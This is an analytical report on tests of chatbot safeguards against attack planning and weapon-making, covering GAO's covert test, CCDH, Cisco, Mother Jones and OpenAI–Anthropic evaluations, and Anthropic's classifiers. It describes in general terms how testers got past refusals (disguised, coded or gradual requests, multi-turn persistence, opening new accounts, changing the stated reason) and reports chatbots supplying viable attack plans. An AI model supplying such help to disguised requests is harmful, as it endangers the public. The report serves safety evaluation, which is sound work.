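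People also learn from refusals, so a user who rewords a request after each one may have a better chance on the tenth try than on the first. The formula then underestimates the overall chance of success. Safeguards can lower that chance by limiting the number of tries. If a company suspended an account after 20 suspicious requests, a user with a 1% chance per try would have an 18% chance of success before the suspension, compared with 95% over 300 tries. This is a strong argument for account monitoring, though it weakens if the user can easily open another account.

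The user also has to recognise a successful answer. Testers have a grader to pick out the best of 300, but a beginner with several conflicting answers may have no way to tell which is right.

### When no attempt succeeds

If a tester sees no successes in *n* independent tries, the chance of success per try could still be above zero, but the tester can say with 95% confidence that it is below about 3/*n*. This limit comes from the probability of *n* failures in a row, which is (1 − *p*)^*n* if the chance of success per try is *p*. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives a value very close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

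If 300 tries at getting past a safeguard all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than about 1% per try. But at 1% per try, a person who made 300 tries would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. To show with the same confidence that a person with 300 tries has less than a 5% chance, testers would need about 17,500 tries without a success. If their grader misses a quarter of real successes, they would need a third more tries.

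The limit applies only to tries like the ones in the test. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 attacks at random from more than 100 million possible combinations, and for some models found none that worked generally. By the 3/*n* rule, up to about 0.3% of the combinations could still work, or some 300,000 attacks, if the sample was representative. The rule doesn't cover attacks outside the pool. When an experienced red-teamer picked the combinations instead, the researchers found roughly ten times as many general failures in the models that had any.

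### Time to the first general failure

Because persistence matters, some testers measure how long experts take to get past the safeguards. They usually look for a universal jailbreak, a reusable way of changing requests that works across a whole subject. Suppose a project needs answers to 20 questions. If each question needs a separate jailbreak that takes five hours to find, the user spends 100 hours. If the user finds a universal jailbreak in five hours, each question then takes very little extra time.

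*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a fuller measure, a curve that relates the time someone spends evading safeguards to the number of requests they get answered from a fixed set. Unlike a single time measurement, the curve shows whether evading the safeguards gets easier after the first success.

The time testers take to get past a safeguard is easier to relate to a real attacker than a percentage, but it depends on their skill, their tools and any help from the developer. It is also very imprecise if only one team tries once. Suppose a team succeeds after ten hours, and its chance of success was the same in every hour. The 95% confidence interval for such a team's average time would run from about 3 hours to almost 400. An expert's time is also a poor guide to a beginner's, because a beginner might take far longer, or might copy the expert's method from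 a website in minutes.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI uses money instead of time, estimating what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak with its toolkit. Where it found none, it gives a lower bound, which was about $14,000 for the two strongest models. FAR.AI says this doesn't certify that a model is safe. The sum may not be much of a financial barrier either, since *An Example Safety Case* defines a novice attacker as someone with little relevant experience and up to $30,000 to spend.

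The definition of a general failure can also change the result. FAR.AI requires success on more than 75% of the requests in a subject, as its graders count them. Those graders missed 23.6% of real successes. If the misses were evenly spread, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach an average score of 75%. In biology the graders missed 33%, so even an attack that always worked would average only 67%. Timm and colleagues found some universal jailbreaks in biology, so the misses are probably uneven, but their counts are still more likely to be too low than too high.

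Google DeepMind's paper acknowledges that although red-teaming can measure how hard it is to get at a dangerous capability, researchers don't yet know how to estimate overall risk from that measurement.

### Why results expire

Timm and colleagues tested the latest models from four developers in the week of 29 June 2026. By the week of 13 July, three of the four had released newer models, so the researchers had to test again. Updates do not always strengthen safeguards. Grok 4.5 had none of the general failures in biology that they had found in Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more in the other four subjects. Safeguards can also get weaker without any update, because people invent new jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute therefore advises developers to reassess their safeguards regularly.

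After GAO's covert test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 answers from that test. IBTimes UK reported that, according to OpenAI, the newer model generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. OpenAI ran the check itself, and even if its count is right, the investigators had chosen those requests by trial and error against an older model. A fair repeat would let them start again and adapt their requests to the new one.

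## What did the US government's covert test of four chatbots find?

In spring 2026, GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and tried to get each one to help plan an attack in the United States. All four refused some requests but eventually gave information that GAO judged an attacker could use. GAO reported the results in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814), dated 16 October 2026 and released to the public on 18 November.

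Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the study as ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. GAO usually reviews government programmes and recommends improvements to the agencies that run them. This report makes no recommendations because it concerns private companies' products, as Kevin Walsh, one of its two authors, explained in a GAO video that FedScoop summarised.

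### How GAO set up the test

GAO worked on the audit from December 2025 to October 2026, according to CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026). It used survey and web-traffic data to identify the four most-used platforms as of April 2026, and it consulted experts to choose two scenarios: a mass-casualty bombing and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic damage.

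GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario. This kept the investigators from giving a particular company the scenario they expected to be easier, but two platforms per scenario are far too few for chance to even out the differences between the platforms.

The developers did not know about the test while it was under way. In the New Hampshire Public Radio interview *Hassan says AI regulation, investigating tech outages will be top priorities* (2026), Hassan described four undercover investigators who questioned the platforms "as a bad actor would". Homeland Security News Wire lists the tested versions as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. The GPT-5 series includes more than one model, so the list does not show exactly which ones the investigators used.

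The report calls the platforms A, B, C and D without saying which is which. It also leaves out the prompts and the exact methods that got past the safeguards, so that readers can't copy them. GAO says only that its investigators used common techniques. According to Homeland Security News Wire, these included requests in code as well as disguised and gradual ones. The published results therefore don't show how well circuitous prompting would have worked by itself.

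### What the chatbots provided

In the explosive-device scenario, both platforms gave information on building and detonating a device. In the grid scenario, both gave information on carrying out an attack. Only the explosive-device tests therefore provide much evidence about instructions for making weapons, and the grid tests are mainly evidence about attack planning. All four platforms suggested where to attack, and three suggested when.

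Each platform took less than 12 hours to produce the information. GAO cautions that the time could vary for many reasons, including the topic and the user's experience. NHPR's summary of the study omits this caution and says users can "easily" bypass the safeguards within about 12 hours. The test shows that government investigators could bypass the safeguards in that time, but they may have been much better at it than most people.

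Both platforms in the explosive-device scenario refused at first but "eventually generated the requested information", in GAO's words, quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. One platform in the grid scenario also refused a request and later answered it.

GAO's table of results has a single row for whether a platform refused requests, removed information or suspended the account. All four platforms have a "yes" in that row, but they did not necessarily each do all three. According to IBTimes UK, one company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, possibly by mistake.

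Both measures came too late to keep the information from the investigators. Deleting an answer does not remove copies the user has already made. A late suspension can still make a second attempt harder, and the company can report what it knows to the police. But account monitoring is the safeguard best suited to detect someone who spends hours on an attack plan, so one suspension in four tests is a poor result.

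### What "largely viable" means

GAO concluded that the plans were "largely viable". Its staff checked them by doing their own research, visiting sites and interviewing experts, who also helped decide which parts the staff could safely verify. The staff changed some of the checks for safety and did not test every instruction, IBTimes UK reported.

GAO's most important check was having experts review the results. According to FedScoop, Walsh said the experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect. Most automated jailbreak tests don't include this kind of check. Still, the expert review doesn't show that a beginner could follow the instructions.

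GAO also found mistakes. One suggested date didn't match any scheduled event, one map put roads in the wrong places, and one plan didn't account for walls that would have blocked the view. These planning mistakes are only slightly reassuring, because an attacker could catch them by looking at a calendar or visiting the site. A beginner would find it much harder to notice a mistake in instructions for making a device.

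Some of GAO's wording is stronger than "largely viable". GAO says on its web page for the report that the prompts "produced verified, feasible attacks", and FedScoop quotes its conclusion that malicious actors who carried out the plans "could have caused grave harm". But GAO also said that the success of a real attack would depend on circumstances beyond the information the platforms supplied, MeriTalk reported. The evidence best supports "largely viable", because the investigators checked the information but nobody carried out an attack.

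### No comparison with a web search

All four companies sent GAO written comments, which it printed in the report. According to CBS News, Anthropic did not deny that persistent testers who lie about their purpose can get an AI system to produce harmful content. Anthropic mainly objected that GAO had not measured what investigators could have done without a chatbot, so the test could not show any uplift.

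GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its investigation, according to IBTimes UK. This is a fair, if limited, answer, because Hassan had asked how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes, and GAO could describe that without comparing chatbots with anything else.

In passages quoted by CBS News, GAO wrote that the details "were not novel" and that many were available on the internet, but that plans that "could have taken weeks or months" took hours with AI. It added that the platforms could suggest ideas that basic research would not readily have found. GAO tested neither of these claims about AI's advantages, though both are plausible. It measured the hours spent with the chatbots but seems only to have estimated the weeks or months without them. If the same investigators could have assembled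 the plans in two days with a search engine, the chatbots would have saved them only a day or so.

GAO could have added a comparison without much difficulty. It could have given a second group of similar investigators the same two scenarios but only search engines and libraries to work with, then had the same experts judge both sets of plans without knowing which was which. With only a few plans per group, the result would have been rough, but still better evidence than an estimate. Other researchers have used experiments of this kind to study the separate question of whether chatbots provide uplift in general.

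### Who supplied the details

OpenAI objected that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators, outside research and GAO's own analysis. The company asked GAO to clarify where the details in the plans came from.

According to MeriTalk, the investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, outside sources and their own experience. GAO responded by pointing to additional information in its methodology and said that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. IBTimes UK reported that GAO also defended its approach by saying it aimed to examine how people could use commercial AI maliciously.

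GAO's approach is realistic in that a real attacker would also combine a chatbot's answers with other sources, but GAO's reply doesn't show how much of each plan came from the chatbot. Suppose a plan needs ten essential details. If the chatbot supplies nine and an experienced investigator fills in the tenth without much thought, the plan may be viable, while a beginner with the same nine gets stuck. If the chatbot supplies only three and the investigator finds the rest, the plan may be just as viable, but the chatbot has contributed much less. GAO could resolve this without publishing anything dangerous by labeling each detail with its source and having an independent reviewer with the right clearance check the labels.

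The same problem affects how one counts failures. Walsh described a discussion with one company about more than 300 of GAO's prompts. Its representatives said the model had given benign answers to about a third, refused a third, and redirected the rest towards something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, according to FedScoop, but he answered that GAO had still got the information it was after.

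Walsh did not name the company, but OpenAI gave a similar total and said three responses fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325 responses it reviewed, they made up just under 1%. GAO counted its test of ChatGPT as a success for the investigators. Both assessments can be right, because OpenAI counted individual answers and GAO judged the result of the whole project. A few key answers may be enough for an attacker, even if the chatbot refuses many other requests.

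If OpenAI judged each response separately, its count would also miss harmful requests that the investigators had divided into innocuous parts.

### Whether the results still apply

Every company said it had improved its safeguards since the tests, and Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. MeriTalk reported that GAO agreed the tests captured only one point in time. But Hassan told NHPR that "the older models are still out there" and that companies should not be "learning in public at the nation's expense".

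The strength of her reply depends on how easy the old models are to get. A company can withdraw an old version of a chatbot that it runs itself, or put new classifiers around it. Judging her reply therefore requires knowing whether the public can still use the tested version of each of the four chatbots, and with what safeguards, not just that old models exist.

The companies' claims of improvement also need evidence. In a letter quoted by Scripps News, SpaceXAI, as GAO calls the maker of Grok, wrote that it had improved "every layer" of its technology and had configured its models to refuse requests with harmful intent "even when that intent is hidden". If the models did this reliably, circuitous prompting would hardly work on Grok any more. But a model can at most pick up clues that a user has failed to hide, and only a new test by outsiders could show how often it does so.

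OpenAI is the only one of the four companies that press accounts describe as rerunning GAO's requests. According to FedScoop, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused and offered safer alternatives more often, and that it refused the requests that had led to the three responses OpenAI considered failures. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked these results.

The investigators had fitted their requests to an older model, and three refusals are also a very small sample. Suppose OpenAI made each of the three requests once, and each had the same independent chance of getting a harmful answer. Even if that chance were 63%, the model would refuse all three 5% of the time.

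A general rise in refusals is hard to interpret as well. About a third of the prompts that Walsh discussed had received benign answers. A model that refused more of those might block some useful steps towards an attack, or it might just refuse harmless questions. Readers could tell which only if OpenAI reported the change separately for harmful and harmless requests.

The replay on GPT-6 Astra does not show that later models keep the gains. In safety documentation for two newer models, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says it adjusted the models' refusals of high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". The company evidently looked for the problem and acted on it.

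Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings and asked for any further detail that would help it reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards, CBS News reported. GAO has good reason to keep its prompts from the public, but a much weaker reason to keep them from the company whose chatbot answered them, because the company needs to reproduce the failure in order to fix it.

### What four successes in four tests can show

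GAO conceded to Anthropic that it had run too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the platforms. One can still calculate the most that four successes in four tests could show.

Suppose that every test had the same chance *p* of success, and that the result of one test had no effect on the others. The chance of four successes in a row would then be *p* × *p* × *p* × *p*, or *p*⁴. If *p* were 30%, this would happen less than 1% of the time, so a rate that low would be hard to reconcile with the results. A one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *p* at which four straight successes would happen exactly 5% of the time:

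*p*⁴ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.47.

Under these assumptions, GAO's results would support a success rate of at least about 47%. The same calculation gives much lower minimums for smaller groups of tests.

| Tests | Successes | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Any one chatbot | 1 of 1 | 5% |
| Both explosive-device tests | 2 of 2 | 22% |
| All four tests | 4 of 4 | 47% |

Nobody can rank the companies on these results, because one success for each chatbot (first row) is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 5% to 100%. The second row is the most relevant to weapon-making, because only those two tests sought instructions for building a weapon. It would take 29 consecutive successes to support a claim that such tests succeed at least 90% of the time.

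Even the 47% lower bound is too high, because it falsely assumes that the four tests were independent draws from one population. GAO chose the four most popular chatbots, which may have stronger or weaker safeguards than others, and it used two quite different scenarios. It also ran all the tests itself. If its investigators shared a technique that happened to work on all four chatbots, the last three successes would add little evidence to the first. In the extreme case, where one success guaranteed the other three, the four tests would count as one and the lower bound would drop to 5%.

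The bound also applies only to tests like GAO's. In each test, government investigators spent up to 12 hours on a chatbot and could keep trying after a refusal. So 47% doesn't measure the chance that a single reworded request gets an answer, or how often a would-be attacker without the investigators' experience would succeed.

None of this weakens GAO's more basic finding, which doesn't depend on statistics. In spring 2026, a determined user could get past safeguards on each of the four services.

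### The planned Senate hearings

Hassan is due to chair the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs from January 2027. She has announced that one of its first hearings will examine the risks AI poses to homeland security and critical infrastructure. She told NHPR that the committee would hear from experts on the vulnerabilities of AI systems.

She also wants legislation, mainly to prohibit companies from releasing a new model until they have shown that it has safeguards against the kind of misuse GAO found. She would hold companies to a high standard for reporting to law enforcement users who attempt such misuse, and would look into defences for critical infrastructure, possibly including defensive AI. Other committees oversee other parts of AI safety, and Hassan said Democrats intended to combine the committees' work into one package and pass it as quickly as they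 could. Asked about the risks of regulation, she said common rules would keep competition from becoming "a race to the bottom".

The release rule would require Congress or a regulator to decide what counts as proof. GAO's method is good at exposing failures, but a company could not prove much by passing one test. If investigators could get past a model's safeguards in half of these tests, the model would have an even chance of passing any single one. The rule would also not affect the older models that Hassan mentioned unless it covered models already on the market.

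The reporting rule would depend on companies noticing the users it covers. In GAO's tests, only one company suspended an investigator's account, and it did so after the investigator had finished. The rule would also need a threshold, since most people an automated system flags are likely to be innocent.

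## How often have other tests got through?

GAO's four trials were too few to show how often chatbots' safeguards fail. Between summer 2025 and July 2026, campaigners, journalists, a security company and two of the developers ran their own tests. The rates they reported range from about 2% to 100%. Much of that spread reflects what the testers asked for, how openly they asked and how long they persisted, so equally safe chatbots may have very different rates in different tests.

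### Plain requests

Judging what circuitous prompting adds requires a baseline for how often chatbots answer people who hide very little. The closest thing to one is a joint test of ten chatbots, published in March 2026 by CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit that campaigns against online abuse. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers created accounts as 13-year-old boys and ran 18 scenarios in November and December 2025, including school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of synagogues.

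Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* describes how the researchers revealed a violent interest through clues such as racist remarks and the vocabulary of misogynist online groups, then asked about places to attack and weapons to use. In two of the published examples, the user talked about making a politician, or women in general, "pay". The researchers used no cover story, so a chatbot that detected the clues had good reason to refuse.

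Eight of the ten chatbots assisted in more than half of their responses, according to CCDH's key findings, reproduced in Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. Perplexity assisted in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude (68%) and Snapchat's My AI (54%) refused in more than half. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time on average and discouraged violence in 12% of cases, and that ChatGPT helped in 61%.

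Press accounts of the test differ, mostly in small ways. Gizmodo's 76% figure covers only the US accounts. The Irish Examiner wrote that both Claude and My AI "persistently refused", but My AI refused only 54% of the time. The newspaper also attributes an answer about bombs to ChatGPT, while CCDH attributes what looks like the same answer to Gemini in its key findings.

If each chatbot gave the same number of answers in each of the 18 scenarios, its total must be a multiple of 18, and 72 is the smallest multiple that fits all the published percentages. With 72 answers each, the 14-point gap between Claude and My AI would have a margin of error of about 16 points, so it could be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and Perplexity could not. Gizmodo also judged the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour.

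OpenAI called the research methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since updated its model to better detect and refuse violent requests. The best argument for its complaint is that many of the answers were ordinary facts, such as the maps of a high school campus that ChatGPT supplied, which a visitor could find in seconds. Counting a map as assistance will produce a much higher rate than counting only instructions for building something dangerous.

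Under OpenAI's rule on revealed intent, giving a campus map to someone interested in school violence is a failure, even if the map adds little to what a web search would find. The rule applies only if the clues are clear enough, though, and the researchers decided how clear to make them. Their test is therefore good evidence that chatbots overlooked signs of violent intent, but it does little to show that they gave away anything hard to find.

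Google replied that the researchers had used an older model that no longer powers Gemini, and that the chatbot had responded appropriately to some of the prompts. Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem and was improving its AI's ability to recognise intent "even when the prompts themselves appear benign". Many of the final questions would indeed have looked harmless without the conversation before them.

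The test provides little evidence about making weapons. Its published examples about guns are about choosing or buying one, and most of the others are about locations and tactics, so its 75% rate applies mainly to attack planning.

Anthropic asked plainly for weapon-making instructions in a test of OpenAI's models. In June and early July 2025, the two companies ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, and had another copy score the results. It tested four OpenAI models and, for comparison, two of its own.

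GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's general-purpose models, cooperated with harmful requests that included improvised bomb recipes and advice on terrorist attacks. A request occasionally needed several retries or a flimsy pretext, but in most cases "a simple direct request would suffice". Claude Opus 4 complied with many of the same requests but resisted more and often needed a more elaborate pretext. OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the most cautious, though o3 refused inappropriately in only about 4% of conversations and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%.

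An ordinary ChatGPT user might not have got the same answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were most permissive when the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, encouraged them to cooperate. Developers using OpenAI's models can write their own system prompts, but OpenAI adds its own instructions and filters to ChatGPT. Both companies had also relaxed some of the filters outside the models so that the tests could run. The tests therefore measured the models' trained refusals without some of the other safeguards.

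Anthropic's test also has no success rate comparable with CCDH's. Its scores depend heavily on a "fairly arbitrary" set of 250 starting prompts, so Bowman and colleagues warn that only clear differences between models are meaningful, not the absolute values. A Claude model did the scoring and could have favoured other Claude models. The researchers hid the models' identities from it, except where a model named itself, but a familiar style of answer could still have influenced the scores.

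OpenAI replied in its half of the exchange that Anthropic's misuse tests broadly matched the work OpenAI was already doing to reduce illicit advice. It said GPT-5, which was released too late to be tested, was significantly better in this area, partly because of safe-completion training.

### Reworded requests

OpenAI (2025) focused on jailbreaks in its half of the exchange. It took 60 questions that its policies prohibit and asked each in about 20 variations, making roughly 1,200 attempts per model. The variations included technical tricks as well as roundabout wording, and the questions covered many policy areas. The published examples concern matters such as racism, housing discrimination and a restaurant inspection, so the results are only indirect evidence about weapons.

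The main score is the average safety, on a scale from 0 to 1, of a model's answers to the 10% of attempts that did the most harm. This is much stricter than an ordinary success rate. Suppose a model completely resists 95% of 1,200 attempts and completely fails the other 60. Its attack success rate is 5%, but it scores only 0.5 because the failures make up half of the worst 120 attempts. Mistaking that score for the share of all attempts resisted would make the model seem ten times as vulnerable as it was.

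OpenAI found that o3, o4-mini and both Claude models were strongly resistant, though each failed at least a few times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed more often. The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI concluded that mistakes by its automatic grader explained most of the difference. The grader tended to record a failure when a model declined subtly or redirected the user instead of refusing bluntly, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. When a company tests a rival's model with a grader developed on its own models, the score may partly reflect how closely the rival's refusals resemble its own.

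Both Claude models also failed on a few of the original, unreworded questions. Some failures in a jailbreak test would therefore have happened without the jailbreak, and a fair estimate of rewording's effect requires subtracting them.

OpenAI's other jailbreak test comes closer to circuitous prompting and involves nothing dangerous. OpenAI told each model to act as a maths tutor who guides a student without giving away the answer, then used ordinary arguments to try to get the answer out of it. OpenAI considers such arguments more likely in real use than technical tricks. Its own o3 and o4-mini did very well. So did Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched off, which means it did not write out intermediate steps before answering. Sonnet 4 even did better in this mode than Opus 4 did with reasoning on. However, a model's result on this test may not predict how well it withholds weapon instructions,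 because it has had separate training on dangerous subjects, which could make it more or less resistant there.

NBC News used jailbreaks to ask about the dangerous subjects themselves, and its test is the most relevant to weapon-making of those by journalists and campaigners. *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (NBC News, October 2025) describes tests of four of OpenAI's most advanced models, two of them available in ChatGPT. The tests produced hundreds of harmful responses, and TechRepublic reported that these included instructions for explosives, chemical weapons and biological agents.

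Hundreds of harmful responses are too many to dismiss as a rare accident, but the rate of failure depends on the number of attempts. If 300 harmful answers came from 400 attempts, the safeguards hardly worked, whereas 300 from 30,000 would mean they stopped 99% of attempts. Two of the four models were not available in ChatGPT, so their answers are evidence about OpenAI's models but not about the chatbot that most of its users know.

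### Persistence

On 14 April 2026 a Mother Jones reporter opened a free ChatGPT account and simulated planning a mass shooting, to test how far an ordinary account could get in one sitting. He never stated that he intended to kill anyone, but he came close, and his questions became steadily more suspicious. The test therefore falls between a plain request and a roundabout one. He asked about weapon choice, training and tactics, but not about making a weapon.

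The safeguards on his first account seemed to hold once he hinted at a purpose outside a shooting range. He then set up another account in about a minute, and this time ChatGPT gave him extensive and often enthusiastic advice in a conversation of about 20 minutes. It became more guarded towards the end, but he got round at least one late refusal by giving a different reason for asking.

The reporter does not know why the second attempt went further. The two conversations differed, and chance may also have played a part. One success in two attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The more useful finding is that he could easily have escaped any limit tied to a single account.

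He drew his questions from 14 years of reporting on mass shootings. A threat-assessment expert who reviewed the whole exchange and asked Mother Jones not to name him considered the approach valid and called the safeguards sporadic at best. OpenAI sent statements about its cooperation with police and its work on safety but declined to answer questions about the test.

Cisco has measured persistence on a much larger scale. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested commercial models with single requests and with conversations of several turns. They argue that the usual practice of reporting only a single-request success rate is a poor basis for security decisions. Their test covered harmful requests in general and was not specific to weapons.

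All 15 models were easier to get past over several turns than with a single request. Success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single requests and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). DIGIT reports that the rates rose from 2–4% to 11–16% for Anthropic's Claude models, from 2.7% to 24.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from 18.1% to 73.4% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A Claude model had the lowest rate for single requests, but Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest for conversations.

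GPT-5.4's rate rose by 22 percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro's by 55. GPT-5.4 looks more sensitive to persistence when the rises are expressed as multiples, because its rate rose ninefold and Gemini 3 Pro's rose fourfold. The final rate matters more than the multiple to someone deciding how far to trust either model with a persistent user.

It is also unclear how much of the increase comes from the conversation itself. A conversation gives the user several tries, which would raise the success rate even if nothing said earlier had any effect. Ten independent tries at GPT-5.4's single-request rate would succeed about 24% of the time, close to the rate that Cisco measured for conversations. For Gemini 3 Pro, six or seven tries would be enough to come close to its conversation rate. Testers could separate the two explanations by repeating a single request as many times as a conversation has turns.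 A developer should concentrate on limiting tries if the repeated requests succeed as often as conversations, and on how the model follows a conversation over time if they succeed much less often.

In July 2026, Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*. The result alone does not show how serious the failures were, because the information could have been anything from a textbook fact to specialist advice.

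The Next Web put an 88% success rate in the same headline. That figure matches the highest rate in Cisco's general test in May, which was for a version of Grok. The biological test covered only ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, so the figure does not show that any of them answers 88% of questions about biological weapons.

Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the models' own safeguards are not enough. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with each other, and CCDH, which campaigns for tighter control of technology companies, also have an interest in what their tests find. These interests don't make the results wrong, but they are a good reason to want someone else to repeat the tests.

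### The results side by side

| Test | Date | Models | Kind of request | Size | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Bowman and colleagues) | June–July 2025 | Four from OpenAI, two from Anthropic | Mostly plain; weapon-making, attack planning and other misuse | About 1,250 conversations | Scores only; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated most |
| OpenAI | Summer 2025 | Two from Anthropic, four from OpenAI | Jailbreaks of many kinds; many subjects | About 1,200 attempts per model | Scores only; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 resisted least |
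| NBC News | Published October 2025 | Four from OpenAI | Jailbreaks; weapon-making | A series of tests | Hundreds of harmful answers |
| CCDH and CNN | November–December 2025 | Ten chatbots | Plain; mainly attack planning | 18 scenarios, probably 72 answers per chatbot | 75% on average; 61% for ChatGPT |
| Mother Jones | April 2026 | ChatGPT | Partly disguised; attack planning | Two accounts | Extensive help on one of the two |
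| Cisco (Conley and Chang) | Published May 2026 | 15 commercial models | Single requests and conversations; harmful requests in general | Both methods on every model | 2.2–64.9% for single requests; 7.9–88.3% for conversations |
| Cisco | July 2026 | ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Conversations; biological weapons | Up to five turns | Some information from all three |

### Why the rates differ

The subject of the request probably matters most, because a question about a building or a shop looks more innocent than one about making a weapon. Suppose a chatbot helps with 60% of suspicious questions about places and 3% of requests for weapon-making instructions. It will fail 54% of the time in a test where nine-tenths of the requests concern places and the rest concern weapon-making, but 9% of the time with those proportions reversed. The mix of requests could produce a similar gap between CCDH's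 results and those of a weapons benchmark, even if the chatbots had not changed.

The tests also measure different things. CCDH counted responses, Cisco compared single requests with whole conversations, and OpenAI averaged the worst tenth of the attempts. GAO's covert test judged a whole plan after up to 12 hours of work. A chatbot can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, one that refuses most harmful requests may still answer at least one in most long conversations.

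The safeguards also differed. CCDH and Mother Jones used chatbots as the public does, with the companies' usual filters and account checks. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models through an interface for software developers, with some filters relaxed. The same model would probably fail more often under the second arrangement, but neither company repeated its tests with the filters on, so the size of the difference is unknown.

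Published tests by journalists probably overstate how often such attempts succeed, because a chatbot that refuses everything makes much less of a story than one that helps to plan a shooting. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is less prone to this selection effect, because the companies agreed to it in advance and published unflattering results about their own models.

### Which comparisons hold up

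CCDH's and Cisco's success rates can't be compared directly, because the two tests asked for different things, from different models, and counted success differently. CCDH's plain requests succeeded about 75% of the time and Cisco's conversations succeeded 25% of the time with GPT-5.4, but this doesn't show that plain requests work better than roundabout ones. A sound comparison would put the same harmful request to the same model in both a plain and a roundabout form. OpenAI came close to this by trying its 60 questions with and without changes. Cisco's paired rates are useful for a similar reason, although they measure persistence more than wording.

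ChatGPT's 61% in late 2025 and GPT-5.4's 25% in 2026 come from different tests, so they don't show that the safeguards improved. Only repeating one of those tests on both versions could show that. The average of 75% is not a typical user's chance of getting help, because it gives a little-used chatbot the same weight as ChatGPT, which helped less often than average.

Comparisons between models within a single test are more reliable, because the models were given similar requests and had the same grader. Even then, only large differences are informative, because OpenAI's test had grading errors and CCDH's had a small number of answers.

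A finding is stronger still when tests with different designs agree. Anthropic and OpenAI used different requests, graders and scoring methods, and both found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse than o3. OpenAI took this as evidence that reasoning makes models safer. Reasoning may well help, but the tests don't isolate its effect. In Anthropic's test, Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3 without using extended reasoning. The reasoning model o4-mini did well in OpenAI's jailbreak test but cooperated with misuse more than o3 did in Anthropic's.

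## How much do stronger safeguards help, and what do they cost honest users?

In Anthropic's trials, adding classifiers to a model's trained refusals stopped about 95% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked. The newest version refuses about one ordinary request in 2,000. These results concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and protection is often much weaker in other subjects. Scientists probably receive most of the remaining wrongful refusals.

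### How input and output classifiers work

An input classifier checks a request before the model answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer. Both are separate language models that a developer has retrained for this one task. The output classifier has to check the answer as the chatbot writes it, because users see it appear piece by piece. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes Anthropic's design, in which the output classifier estimates after every token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there.

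The training starts from a "constitution", a written list of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow or block. The list for chemical weapons, for example, allows explanations of high-school chemistry and blocks help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes many requests and answers of each kind. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, keeping each example's label. This teaches the classifier that rewording a harmful request does not make it harmless, a lesson it needs to resist circuitous prompting. Anthropic also adds harmless requests from contractors to reduce over-refusals.

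### Anthropic's trials in 2025

Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively participated. They had to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten CBRN questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Anthropic estimates that they spent 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400.

None of the participants' 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, even though an answer needed only half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer to count as a success. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions. When Anthropic required full detail, the best participant got six answers across all of their reports.

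However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chatbot site. A system that refused everything would have done even better in the challenge, so resistance to jailbreaks means little without the refusal rate.

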